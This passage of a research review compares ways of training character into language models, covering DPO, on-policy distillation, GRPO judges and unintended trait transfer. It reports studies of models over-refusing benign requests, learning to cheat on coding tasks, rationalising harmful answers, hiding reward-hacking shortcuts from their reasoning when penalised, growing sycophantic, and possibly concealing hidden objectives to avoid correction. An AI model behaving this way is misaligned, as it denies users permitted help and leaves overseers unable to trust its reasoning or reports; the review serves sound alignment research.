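The study has no reinforcement learning arm, though the researchers suggest replacing the DPO stage with one. A blogger, mo, tried this in a post also titled *Open Character Training*, training the sycophantic character into Llama 3.1 8B with a reward model trained on the same kind of preference pairs. Reinforcement learning changed the model's ranking of traits more than DPO and SFT did, but the responses became short and repetitive. When mo raised the KL penalty and skipped the initial SFT, both the repetition and the sycophancy disappeared.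 mo concluded that the reward model had learned to recognise the teacher's style instead of the character. This was one person's experiment on one character, and it used a learned reward, so it doesn't show how well a judge given the constitution would have worked.

### A character that fades in emails

In a 2026 follow-up, researchers tested whether the released models' characters appeared outside chat. They gave each model a long system prompt, a list of tools and a task that ended with sending an email, then ran the original type of classifier on the email's text. In chat, macro-F1 (the average F1 across characters) was between 0.86 and 0.94, close to the published 0.86 to 0.95. In the emails, it fell to between 0.29 and 0.55, compared with about 0.09 for guessing. The character came through more clearly when the researchers removed the agent task and asked only for a draft email, so most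 of the loss came from the agent setting.

The experiment included no on-policy model, so it can't show whether DPO's fixed data was to blame. An on-policy model rewarded for staying in character on the same chat prompts would also have had no training with tools or emails. The second training stage did help, since macro-F1 in the emails was only 0.18 to 0.26 after DPO alone. But that stage changed the loss and the content of the data, as well as who wrote it, so we can't tell whether the fresh text caused the improvement.

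Another problem with the measurement is that the classifier was trained on chat responses, so it might miss the same character in a business email. An assistant with a humorous character may also be right to leave jokes out of an email it sends for somebody else. The constitutions don't address this, so weaker expression of the character in such emails isn't clearly unfaithful.

### A teacher that scores every token

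*On-policy distillation* helps separate the effect of fresh responses from the effect of a rule-based reward, because it uses the first without the second. The student writes a response without seeing the constitution. A teacher that has the constitution in its prompt then calculates how likely it would have been to write each of the same tokens. In the simplest version, the advantage of token $y_t$ is

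$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $c$ is the constitution and $\pi_\theta$ is the student. Suppose the student has refused a malware request and begins a second sentence with "Such". If it gave that token a probability of 0.5 and a teacher with the instruction to be brief gives it 0.05, the advantage is ln 0.1, or −2.3. If the student had instead stopped there, with a probability of 0.2 against the teacher's 0.8, the advantage would have been +1.4. Unlike a GRPO reward, the teacher's scores can mark the point at which a lecture began, even when every response in a group lectures the user.

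Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* argues for training on the student's own text because a student trained on the teacher's text learns only from situations the teacher gets into. If the teacher never lectures, for example, its text contains no examples of stopping a lecture halfway through.

When the teacher is the starting model with the constitution in its prompt, the method is called *self-distillation*. The advantage, averaged over the student's responses, is the negative KL divergence from student to teacher, so the best possible student behaves exactly like the prompted model. DPO on pairs from the prompted and unprompted model has the same optimum when β = 1, so any difference between the two methods must come from the path training takes or the point where it stops.

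### Training models to be cautious with money

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, used self-distillation to make models averse to risk with their own resources. They reason that a misaligned but cautious agent might accept a modest, certain payment for cooperating instead of gambling on rebellion. Their constitutions give an exact formula for how much the model should value a gain of $x$ dollars:

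$$u(x) = -e^{-0.01x}$$

Under this formula, a guaranteed $40 is slightly better than a 50% chance of $100, but a 75% chance of $600 is far better than a guaranteed $5. A model that refuses every gamble would therefore also be wrong.

The students trained on 960 open-ended dilemmas, such as whether to leave a secure job for a better-paid one. None of these used the main test's format, a menu of gambles with stated probabilities, but the baselines trained on that format at low stakes. DPO used 600 pairs in which the chosen response followed the formula and the rejected one maximised expected money. SFT used 1,000 worked answers, and a second version of SFT included questions with tied options. The table gives the average share of correct choices at medium, high and astronomical stakes. The 12 constitutions differed in wording and detail.

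| Model | Before training | Distillation, average of 12 | Distillation, best of 12 | DPO | SFT | SFT with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 49% | 54% | 47% | 69% | 52% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 77% | 86% | 11% | 66% | 59% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 32% | 39% | 43% | 19% | 16% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 69% | 91% | 13% | 47% | 89% |

On the Gemma models, DPO achieved almost nothing, and even the average distilled student did far better. Distillation had little advantage on the Qwen models, and on the larger one DPO beat the best student. The teachers of the best students scored between 85% and 88% on all four models, so the constitution worked when it was in Qwen's prompt, but distillation didn't fully train the same behaviour into its weights.

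The Gemma results can't be attributed to fresh responses alone, because the teacher's scores gave a different signal from the preference pairs and the training prompts differed too. Each student also generated 64,000 responses during training, while DPO made three passes through 600 pairs. Gemma improved only after generating about two million tokens, so the amount of training probably mattered.

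The researchers then changed the form of the question, for instance by hiding the choice inside a larger piece of work or making the model act through a tool. Averaged over four such tests, the two best Qwen students chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the baselines. On Gemma, the baselines did as well as the students or better. It is puzzling that the Qwen students scored much higher here than on the main test. One possible reason is that the constitutions tell models to write out their calculations, but the main test's instructions told them not to. The later tests had no instruction against it.

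The wording of the constitution mattered almost as much as the method. On Gemma-4-31B, constitutions that described the model ("I am risk-averse") gave an average score of 80%, while those that described procedures ("Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control") gave 57%. Even the best student on that model was too cautious on every question in a test of close calls, where the formula narrowly favoured the gamble, although its constitution includes the statement "I am risk-averse, not timid".

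### Staying in character for sixty turns

Role-playing provides a cleaner test of fresh responses. *OSPD* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to play characters from books. The teacher was a slowly updated copy of the student that was given a 2,000-token character profile, while the student ended up with only a 100-token summary. GPT-4 scored the results from 1 to 5 on the CharacterBench benchmark.

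| Training | Who writes the responses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Fixed dialogues | 3.00 |
| SFT, then DPO | Stored pairs | 3.15 |
| Distillation from a 72-billion-parameter teacher | Off-policy | 3.27 |
| PPO with rewards for consistency | The current policy | 3.39 |
| *OSPD* | The current policy | 3.51 |
| *OSPD* with off-policy responses | Off-policy | 3.29 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of the source of the responses, which accounts for 0.22 points, more than any other component the researchers removed. PPO, which is on-policy and has a reward for consistency, also beat DPO by 0.24 points. This is one of the few direct comparisons of DPO with an on-policy reward for a character, but the two methods differ in their training signal and loss as well as in the source of their responses.

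The gaps between the methods grew in long conversations. Between 10 and 60 turns, a separate measure of consistency fell from 88.2 to 83.0 for *OSPD*, from 86.0 to 74.0 for PPO and from 82.0 to 60.0 for SFT. The *OSPD* student generated conversations of up to 40 turns during training, so it was trained to recover from its own errors.

Besides distillation, *OSPD* uses an SFT loss, without which the score falls to 3.38, and a judge that discards responses that are badly out of character. Xu and colleagues didn't repeat the main runs with different random seeds and advise caution in interpreting small differences.

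### Whether a judge's reward can do the same job

Kirkby and O'Neill (2026), in *Dense, on-policy, or both?*, compared a teacher's token scores with a judge's reward more directly. They did the research for their employer, Baseten, which sells AI infrastructure, and included a training method the company had developed earlier. They shortened Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and trained Qwen3-4B on questions about violence and privacy. They tested it on 50 unrelated, nonsensical questions that a model ought to challenge. One assumed that programmers would soon accept every suggestion an AI made.

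Only on-policy self-distillation improved on the starting model. The improvement disappeared when the teacher wrote the responses and everything else stayed the same. GRPO with a constitution judge didn't help, and neither did SFT on responses the model had revised after a judge's feedback. The self-distilled model still answered sensible versions of the questions, so it hadn't learned to object to everything.

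This suggests that fresh responses help only when the signal is detailed enough, but 50 questions is a small sample, the company had an interest in the subject, and there was no DPO arm. The GRPO judge also graded responses to safety questions for correctness and tone, which may have given the model little reward for challenging nonsense.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, found nearly the opposite when they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that accepts images. The first two columns of the table show win rates against the starting model, and the last column shows, from a different test, the share of safe requests that the model answered.

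| Training | Safety | Helpfulness | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 95.0% |
| Self-distillation with a constitution | 64.5% | 25.0% | 96.6% |
| GRPO | 63.8% | 50.7% | 51.8% |

Distillation made the model safer but much less helpful. The constitution had made the teacher terse and cautious, and the student copied this. For example, the starting model gave a detailed, critical account of how circuses train elephants, while the distilled one began by refusing. The model trained with GRPO avoided that loss of helpfulness on the first test, but on the other it answered only about half of the safe requests. Wen and colleagues addressed the problem with distillation by first training the teacher on a mixture of constitution-guided and more expressive answers, which improved both safety and helpfulness.

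The two studies used different constitutions, rewards and tests, so they don't settle which signal is better. They do show that distillation trains the model to copy the prompted teacher, including any misreading of the constitution, and that using fresh responses can't fix this. With a judge, the developer can at least add a separate criterion for helpfulness.

### Ending with a constitution judge

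Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, built a longer pipeline that ends with rule-based training. Their constitution requires OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America and prefer six particular cheeses. They included the last two rules because the original model doesn't follow them, which makes learning easy to see.

The researchers first trained each model on synthetic documents about the rules. The model then wrote answers with the constitution in its prompt, and the researchers used the compliant answers for supervised fine-tuning with the constitution removed from the prompt. Finally, they trained it for 60 steps with GRPO, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers against the constitution. After this training, the models almost always chose a listed cheese and an American company.

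GRPO came last, after two other stages had made the behaviour common, so this success doesn't show what GRPO could have done alone. On MASK, a test of honesty, the models lied less often after the first two stages, but after GRPO they lied almost as often as they had originally.

The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking the rules. In one experiment, they rewarded answers to harmful requests that had been rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests and the character-trained models to 60%. By 120 steps, the rates were about the same. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm resisted about as well at first, so that rule didn't cause the delay.

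The constitution still affected the models' written reasoning after it had stopped preventing harmful answers. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models argued that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did this before only 34% of its harmful answers.

In the other experiment, the reward came from programming tasks that a model could pass by cheating. The character-trained models learned to cheat there too. Adding constitution questions to this training, graded by the same judge, didn't reduce the cheating, even though some of the questions were about not gaming a metric. This result is also relevant to the characters that faded in emails, because good conduct rewarded on-policy in conversation didn't carry over to agent tasks.

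Some of the character survived. On written tasks that differed from the programming tasks, the character-trained models cheated about half as often as the original model after the same training. The preference for cheese mostly lasted, but the preference for America often weakened. Khursheed and colleagues did not test DPO and ran the training for each constitution only once, so they can't say whether a character trained with DPO would have lasted as long.

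### Whether a model's own text preserves its motives

Two models can give the same brief refusal for different reasons. One might refuse because its training has made it avoid harm, while the other might be hiding a different objective and behaving well to avoid correction. Some alignment researchers argue that on-policy character training would strengthen whichever motive is already there, because rewarding a model's own good response also rewards the internal processes that produced it. In the second model, this could tie good behaviour more closely to the hidden objective.

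Text from another model might come from different processes than those in the model being trained. Training on it could then teach the model a new way to produce the same behaviour and let the old one weaken. On this view, a developer who suspects a hidden objective should prefer off-policy data, and one who already trusts the model should prefer on-policy data, which would leave its good motives intact.

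Its proponents call this argument speculative, and nobody has tested it directly. It fits the finding that on-policy training tends to stay close to the starting model. It also seems to fit the experiments in which SFT on corrected answers removed a planted objective and GRPO often didn't. But silent groups explain many of those GRPO failures without reference to motives. SFT on another model's text might also change only what the model writes and leave the hidden objective in place.

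A more practical objection to on-policy character training is that its results may vary more from run to run. DPO and SFT use the same data every time, whereas an on-policy model generates its own, so a response that happens to earn a high reward early on can determine what the model practises later. For example, GRPO removed a planted exploit from Llama with two random seeds but failed with a third. A lower learning rate would let the model try more responses before settling on one approach, and repeated runs would show how large the problem is.

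On-policy distillation should be less affected by this, because the teacher provides a fixed target regardless of how the student starts. Even so, scores on Gemma-4-31B ranged from 45% to 91% across the 12 constitutions. Dhoot and colleagues trained on each constitution only once, so some of that spread could be due to chance rather than wording.

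## Unintended traits passed on by pairs, rules and judges

The model that learned safety from a constitution-guided teacher also became less helpful, because the constitution had made the teacher terse. Side effects like this can come from any part of the training signal and are easy to miss, because developers mostly test for the behaviour they meant to train.

### Sycophancy from ordinary-looking pairs

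*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traces one such side effect through the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released its data and a copy of the model from each stage. The researchers asked factual multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly, then challenged each answer with 11 different replies, from "Are you sure?" to an order to correct the mistake. They measured sycophancy as the share of correct answers that the model then changed to wrong ones. This share rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO and stayed about the same through the final stage, reinforcement learning with rewards from verifiers.

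The preference pairs contained no obvious cause of the sycophancy. Only 4% of the 260,000 pairs had more than one turn of conversation, and a user corrected a fact in only 11 pairs. The labels appeared to discourage sycophancy. A judge found that chosen responses endorsed the user's view slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When just one response in a pair endorsed a false claim, it was the chosen response only 10.6% of the time.

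The cause seems to be which models wrote the responses. OLMo's developers built almost half of the pairs with the delta learning recipe, which pairs a stronger model with a weaker one. In these pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. On the sycophancy test, the larger model changed its correct answers 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the labels were swapped. Most of the other pairs came from a pool of 23 models, with GPT-4.1 choosing between their responses. Training on those pairs alone raised sycophancy less than half as much as training on the full dataset did.

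This fits the earlier formula for DPO's optimum when the two responses in each pair come from different sources, because that optimum depends on how the sources differ. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of teachers. The log of the ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy rates.

Model size confounds that correlation. Larger models tend to be more sycophantic, so the ratio also reflects the gap in size and skill between the teachers, and other traits that change with size could contribute. The formula also describes only the prompts in the dataset, and users challenge an answer in almost none of them. The trait must have carried over to the test prompts through the weights that all prompts share, but the researchers didn't identify how.

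The contrast in the loss also matters. SFT on the chosen responses alone raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did. Six other losses that contrast better responses with worse ones, including SimPO and IPO, raised it at least as much as DPO. But the official DPO stage of Tülu 3, which used pairs that a GPT judge had selected from a pool of models, slightly reduced sycophancy. When the researchers regenerated those pairs with the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled.

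### Why filtering did little

Sycophancy grew with the number of preference pairs, much as the model's ability to rank them did. Training on about 75,000 pairs, less than 30% of the dataset, made the model as sycophantic as the full DPO run did.

Blank and colleagues removed the 60,000 pairs ranked most likely to cause sycophancy, but this didn't reduce it either. The technique they used to rank pairs compares two differences in activations: between the models before and after DPO, and between the two responses in each pair. Pairs rank highest when the two differences point the same way. In the technique's original study, removing 30,000 pairs had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%. Blank and colleagues also used another method to select the 25,000 pairs most likely to cause sycophancy. Training on these pairs raised sycophancy by less than 3% compared with training on a random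 selection, and made no difference under OLMo's own settings.

A small difference spread over many pairs would explain these results. Suppose a turn of phrase appears in 51% of chosen responses and 49% of rejected ones. No single pair would look unusual, but across 125,000 pairs the phrase would appear in 2,500 more chosen responses than rejected ones. All the trained models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the test covers only one kind of sycophancy, so the effect could be weaker or stronger elsewhere.

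### Keeping the gains from DPO

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, repeated OLMo's DPO stage and looked for a way to keep the ability it adds without the sycophancy. They work at Goodfire, a company that develops tools for interpreting models. Their method, *reliance shaping*, starts by finding a direction in the model's activations that separates sycophantic replies from others. During DPO, it estimates how much that direction contributes to the margin. One version multiplies how strongly the margin responds to a change along the direction by how far the current activation already lies along it. The loss then penalises the square of this contribution:

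$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu(z,v)^2\big]$$

Here $z$ is the activation, $v$ the sycophancy direction, $\nu$ the contribution and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. The model can still represent sycophancy internally, but the penalty discourages it from using sycophancy to tell chosen responses from rejected ones.

| Method | What it changes | Result |
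|---|---|---|
| Reliance shaping | The loss | Sycophancy near the SFT level, ability near the DPO level |
| Preventative steering | Activations during training | Moderate improvement |
| Data filtering | The set of pairs | Similar to a lower learning rate |
| Reward shaping | The signal from each pair | Similar to a lower learning rate |
| Inoculation prompting | The training prompts | Similar to a lower learning rate |

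The last three methods reduced sycophancy only by reducing everything else the model learned. Fel and colleagues suspect that these methods need examples in which the unwanted behaviour is visible, but their judge labelled less than 1% of the data as sycophantic. Some other versions of reliance shaping failed too, so success depends on how the contribution is estimated. The successful version also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

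Penalising an internal direction could teach a model to represent the same trait in a form the original detector misses. This happened only slightly. The original direction's score for recognising sycophancy fell from 0.981 to 0.931, where 1 is perfect, and a newly fitted classifier still separated the two kinds of reply perfectly. A bigger limitation is that developers must suspect a trait before they can find its direction, so the method offers no protection against traits they haven't thought of.

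### A judge's preference for elephants

In on-policy training, the model writes its own responses, but a judge often evaluates them. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a judge's irrelevant preference can reach a model that never reads the judge's writing. Earlier research on *subliminal learning* had shown that a teacher's text can pass on traits that the text never mentions. Preference labels on a model's own responses can also transmit a judge's traits, so using those responses for DPO doesn't fully prevent unintended traits from being passed on.

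The trained models, or students, were Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. Each wrote lists of either invented words or numbers such as 3.14. The judge was a copy of the student that either had an instruction to love an animal, such as elephants, or had undergone fine-tuning to prefer one. It wrote no verdict. Its score was the log-probability it gave to the student's list:

$$r(x,y) = \log p_{\mathrm{judge}}(y \mid x)$$

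GRPO trained the student on these scores for 80 steps, with eight lists in each group. Kim and Choi then measured how likely the student was to name each animal when asked for its favourite. They paired each run with another that had the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that preferred a different animal, and compared how the two students had changed.

The researchers tried 48 combinations of student, type of judge, type of list and pair of animals. Two were unusable because the student broke the rules for its lists too often. In 17 of the other 46, the student's preference moved towards its judge's animal by more than chance would explain. The effect was small, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by a factor of about 1.07. If one student assigned the two names equal probability, its partner would split them about 52% to 48%. The animals that students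 named in sampled answers barely changed.

Several controls support the conclusion that the judge's preference caused the shift:

- Both students in a pair learned the list format and drifted for other reasons, and comparing them cancels what they had in common. This mattered, because the shared movement varied between 1.4 and 8.5 times as much as the effect itself.
- Six of the 17 positive results came from lists of numbers, which can't contain an animal's name.
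- Checking all twelve animals ruled out a general change in how readily the students named animals.
- Replacing the scores with simple ranks left the transfer intact, as did averaging the score over tokens, so neither the exact spacing of the scores nor the length of the lists was responsible.

The most direct test changed only the reward. For two of the combinations, both judges scored every list, and the researchers split the scores into a shared part $c$, the average, and a difference $s$, half the gap between the student's own judge and the other one:

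$$r = c + \alpha s$$

With α = 1, this is the original reward. With α = 0, the two students receive the same reward for the same list, and the transfer disappeared in both combinations. The students still moved as far from their starting point and followed the list format as well as they did with α = 1. The transfer therefore depended on the difference between the judges, which made up only a few per cent of the variation in the reward.

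The student may have learned something closer to an association with the animal than a liking for it. Judges gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and each animal biased its judge towards larger or smaller numbers. Most of the number bias remained when the judge was told to hate the animal. In training, transfer occurred in five of six combinations with the original instruction to love the animal, and in three with the instruction to hate it.

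The choice of judge makes a large difference. No combination met the researchers' threshold when the judge came from the other model family, and neither did any of 16 combinations with larger judges. Those judges had the same preferences, but these showed up in their scores for different lists, which didn't move the student in the same direction. Using an unrelated model as judge therefore looks like an easy precaution. It isn't possible in on-policy self-distillation, where the teacher is the student's own starting model.

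Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges that had a preference for being rude, harsh or persuasive. Under the judge with a preference for harshness, a Qwen student that wrote only meaningless syllables came to describe itself as harsher than its partner did. But the choices implied by the students' probabilities shifted by at most one percentage point, and in two of the twelve combinations the student moved away from the judge's trait.

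Although these experiments use GRPO and a judge, they differ from rule-based training because the judge had no written rule to apply and its log-probability depends on every token. A judge that answers "yes" or "no" to a question about moralising gives a much coarser signal, which might pass on less of an irrelevant preference, but nobody has shown how much less.

### Rubrics that reward agreement

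A written rule can also contain the error. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, chose 20 desirable-sounding values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write a grading rubric for each. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but the supportiveness rubric rewarded responses that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric rewarded those that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, a second rubric prioritised the opposite. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on each of the 40 rubrics, with a language model as judge.

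They then measured *inappropriate agreement*, in which the model supports or fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. Agreeing with a user who is right therefore does not count as a fault.

| Rubric | Inappropriate agreement after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Emphasises the value | 39.9% |
| Neutral | 37.9% |
| Emphasises its opposite | 36.9% |

For all 20 values, the rubric that emphasised the value produced more inappropriate agreement than the opposite rubric. The average gap grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000, so longer training might have widened it further. About a third of the final gap arose because the opposite rubrics reduced inappropriate agreement below the neutral level.

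The researchers deliberately picked the values from a pool of 3,602, choosing ones likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. With 20 values picked at random, the gap was positive for some and negative for others. The experiment therefore shows that a well-meant rubric can make a model more sycophantic, but not how often this happens. Even with rubrics this explicit, the average effect was modest. By comparison, putting a paragraph about the user in the prompt, without any training, raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average across 14 models.

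GRPO trained in at least some of the behaviour these rubrics rewarded, but that behaviour did not match the intention behind them. A developer who wants a supportive model probably wants it to be kind, not to agree with false claims. Similarly, for the malware rule, a criterion such as "respects the user's wishes" could reward giving in to a user who insists.

Human preference labels may similarly push models trained with DPO towards agreeing with users. In Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. Much of the extra agreement was appropriate, because the user was right. But when users made invalid moral claims, voters on the website Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable response by 23 points, while annotators for another dataset, Community Alignment, slightly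 disfavoured it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on these labels, so it is unclear how much of this preference a model would learn through DPO.

### A penalty on written reasoning

A sound rule can cause harm if it applies to the wrong text. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning the shortcuts.

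Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small run that was not part of any production model. Terms related to shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Those last two percentages are shares of the shortcuts, not of all responses. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common, while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. The much larger fall in related terms would then mean that the model mostly wrote less about each shortcut. This is a rough estimate, because the three measures may not count quite the same things.

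In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the grader, and the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout. This suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the model in the earlier run to stop mentioning them. Other models might respond less strongly to such pressure, since Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, as Cheng (2026) notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. However, hiding the reasoning from the grader may not always prevent the problem. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports that, in simple test environments, penalising a model for mentioning a form of cheating in its final output also removed the mention from its reasoning.

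### Catching the errors before release

These errors enter at different points, so no single test would catch them all.

| Side effect | Where the error enters | Check before release | Would a program-checked rule avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy from DPO pairs | The difference between the models that wrote the responses | Test both source models for the trait | Not if different models still write the pairs |
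| A judge's preference | Small differences in the judge's scores | Compare scores from judges with opposite traits | Yes, if no model contributes to the reward |
| Agreement from value rubrics | The wording of the criteria | Read the rubric and test the model on false claims | Only if a program can check the value |
| Silent shortcuts | The text that the penalty covers | Compare the model's actions with its reasoning | No |

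The DPO problem may be the easiest to prevent, because the developer can test the source models before using them to write pairs. Blank and colleagues recommend using models with similar levels of sycophancy, or a large pool of models. Testing the policy after each training stage also shows which stage caused a change, as it did for OLMo.

A judge's hidden preference is harder to find. In Kim and Choi's experiments, the shared part of the scores was 10 to 100 times larger than the part due to the animal, so an audit of the judge's average behaviour would miss the preference. Before training, they compared how judges with opposite traits scored the student's own responses, and calculated which way those scores would push the student. Of the 12 combinations tested for rudeness, harshness and persuasiveness, the three with the weakest predicted push showed no transfer, and the other nine began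 to move in the predicted direction. Like reliance shaping, this method requires a list of traits to test. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning.

Relying on one kind of evidence can mislead developers. In Google's case, a developer who read only the model's reasoning would have concluded that it was taking fewer shortcuts, even though its solutions showed more signs of them.

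Replacing the judge with a program would remove the judge's hidden preferences, but DPO pairs written by several models could still pass on unintended traits. A program checked the responses in Pyatkin and colleagues' pairs, for example, but some of the five models that wrote them passed far more often than others. The chosen responses therefore probably came disproportionately from those models and reflected any other habits they had. This difference between writers disappears if the current policy writes both responses.

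Program-checked rewards also don't remove a trait the model already has. OLMo's final stage used them on the policy's own responses, and the sycophancy from the DPO stage remained, presumably because nothing in the reward discouraged it. Programs also miss some faults, as with the model that repeated required keywords instead of answering the question. Google's mistake is as easy to make with a program as with a judge. If a program deducted points whenever "shortcut" appeared anywhere in a response, including the reasoning, the policy could keep its reward by using a different word.
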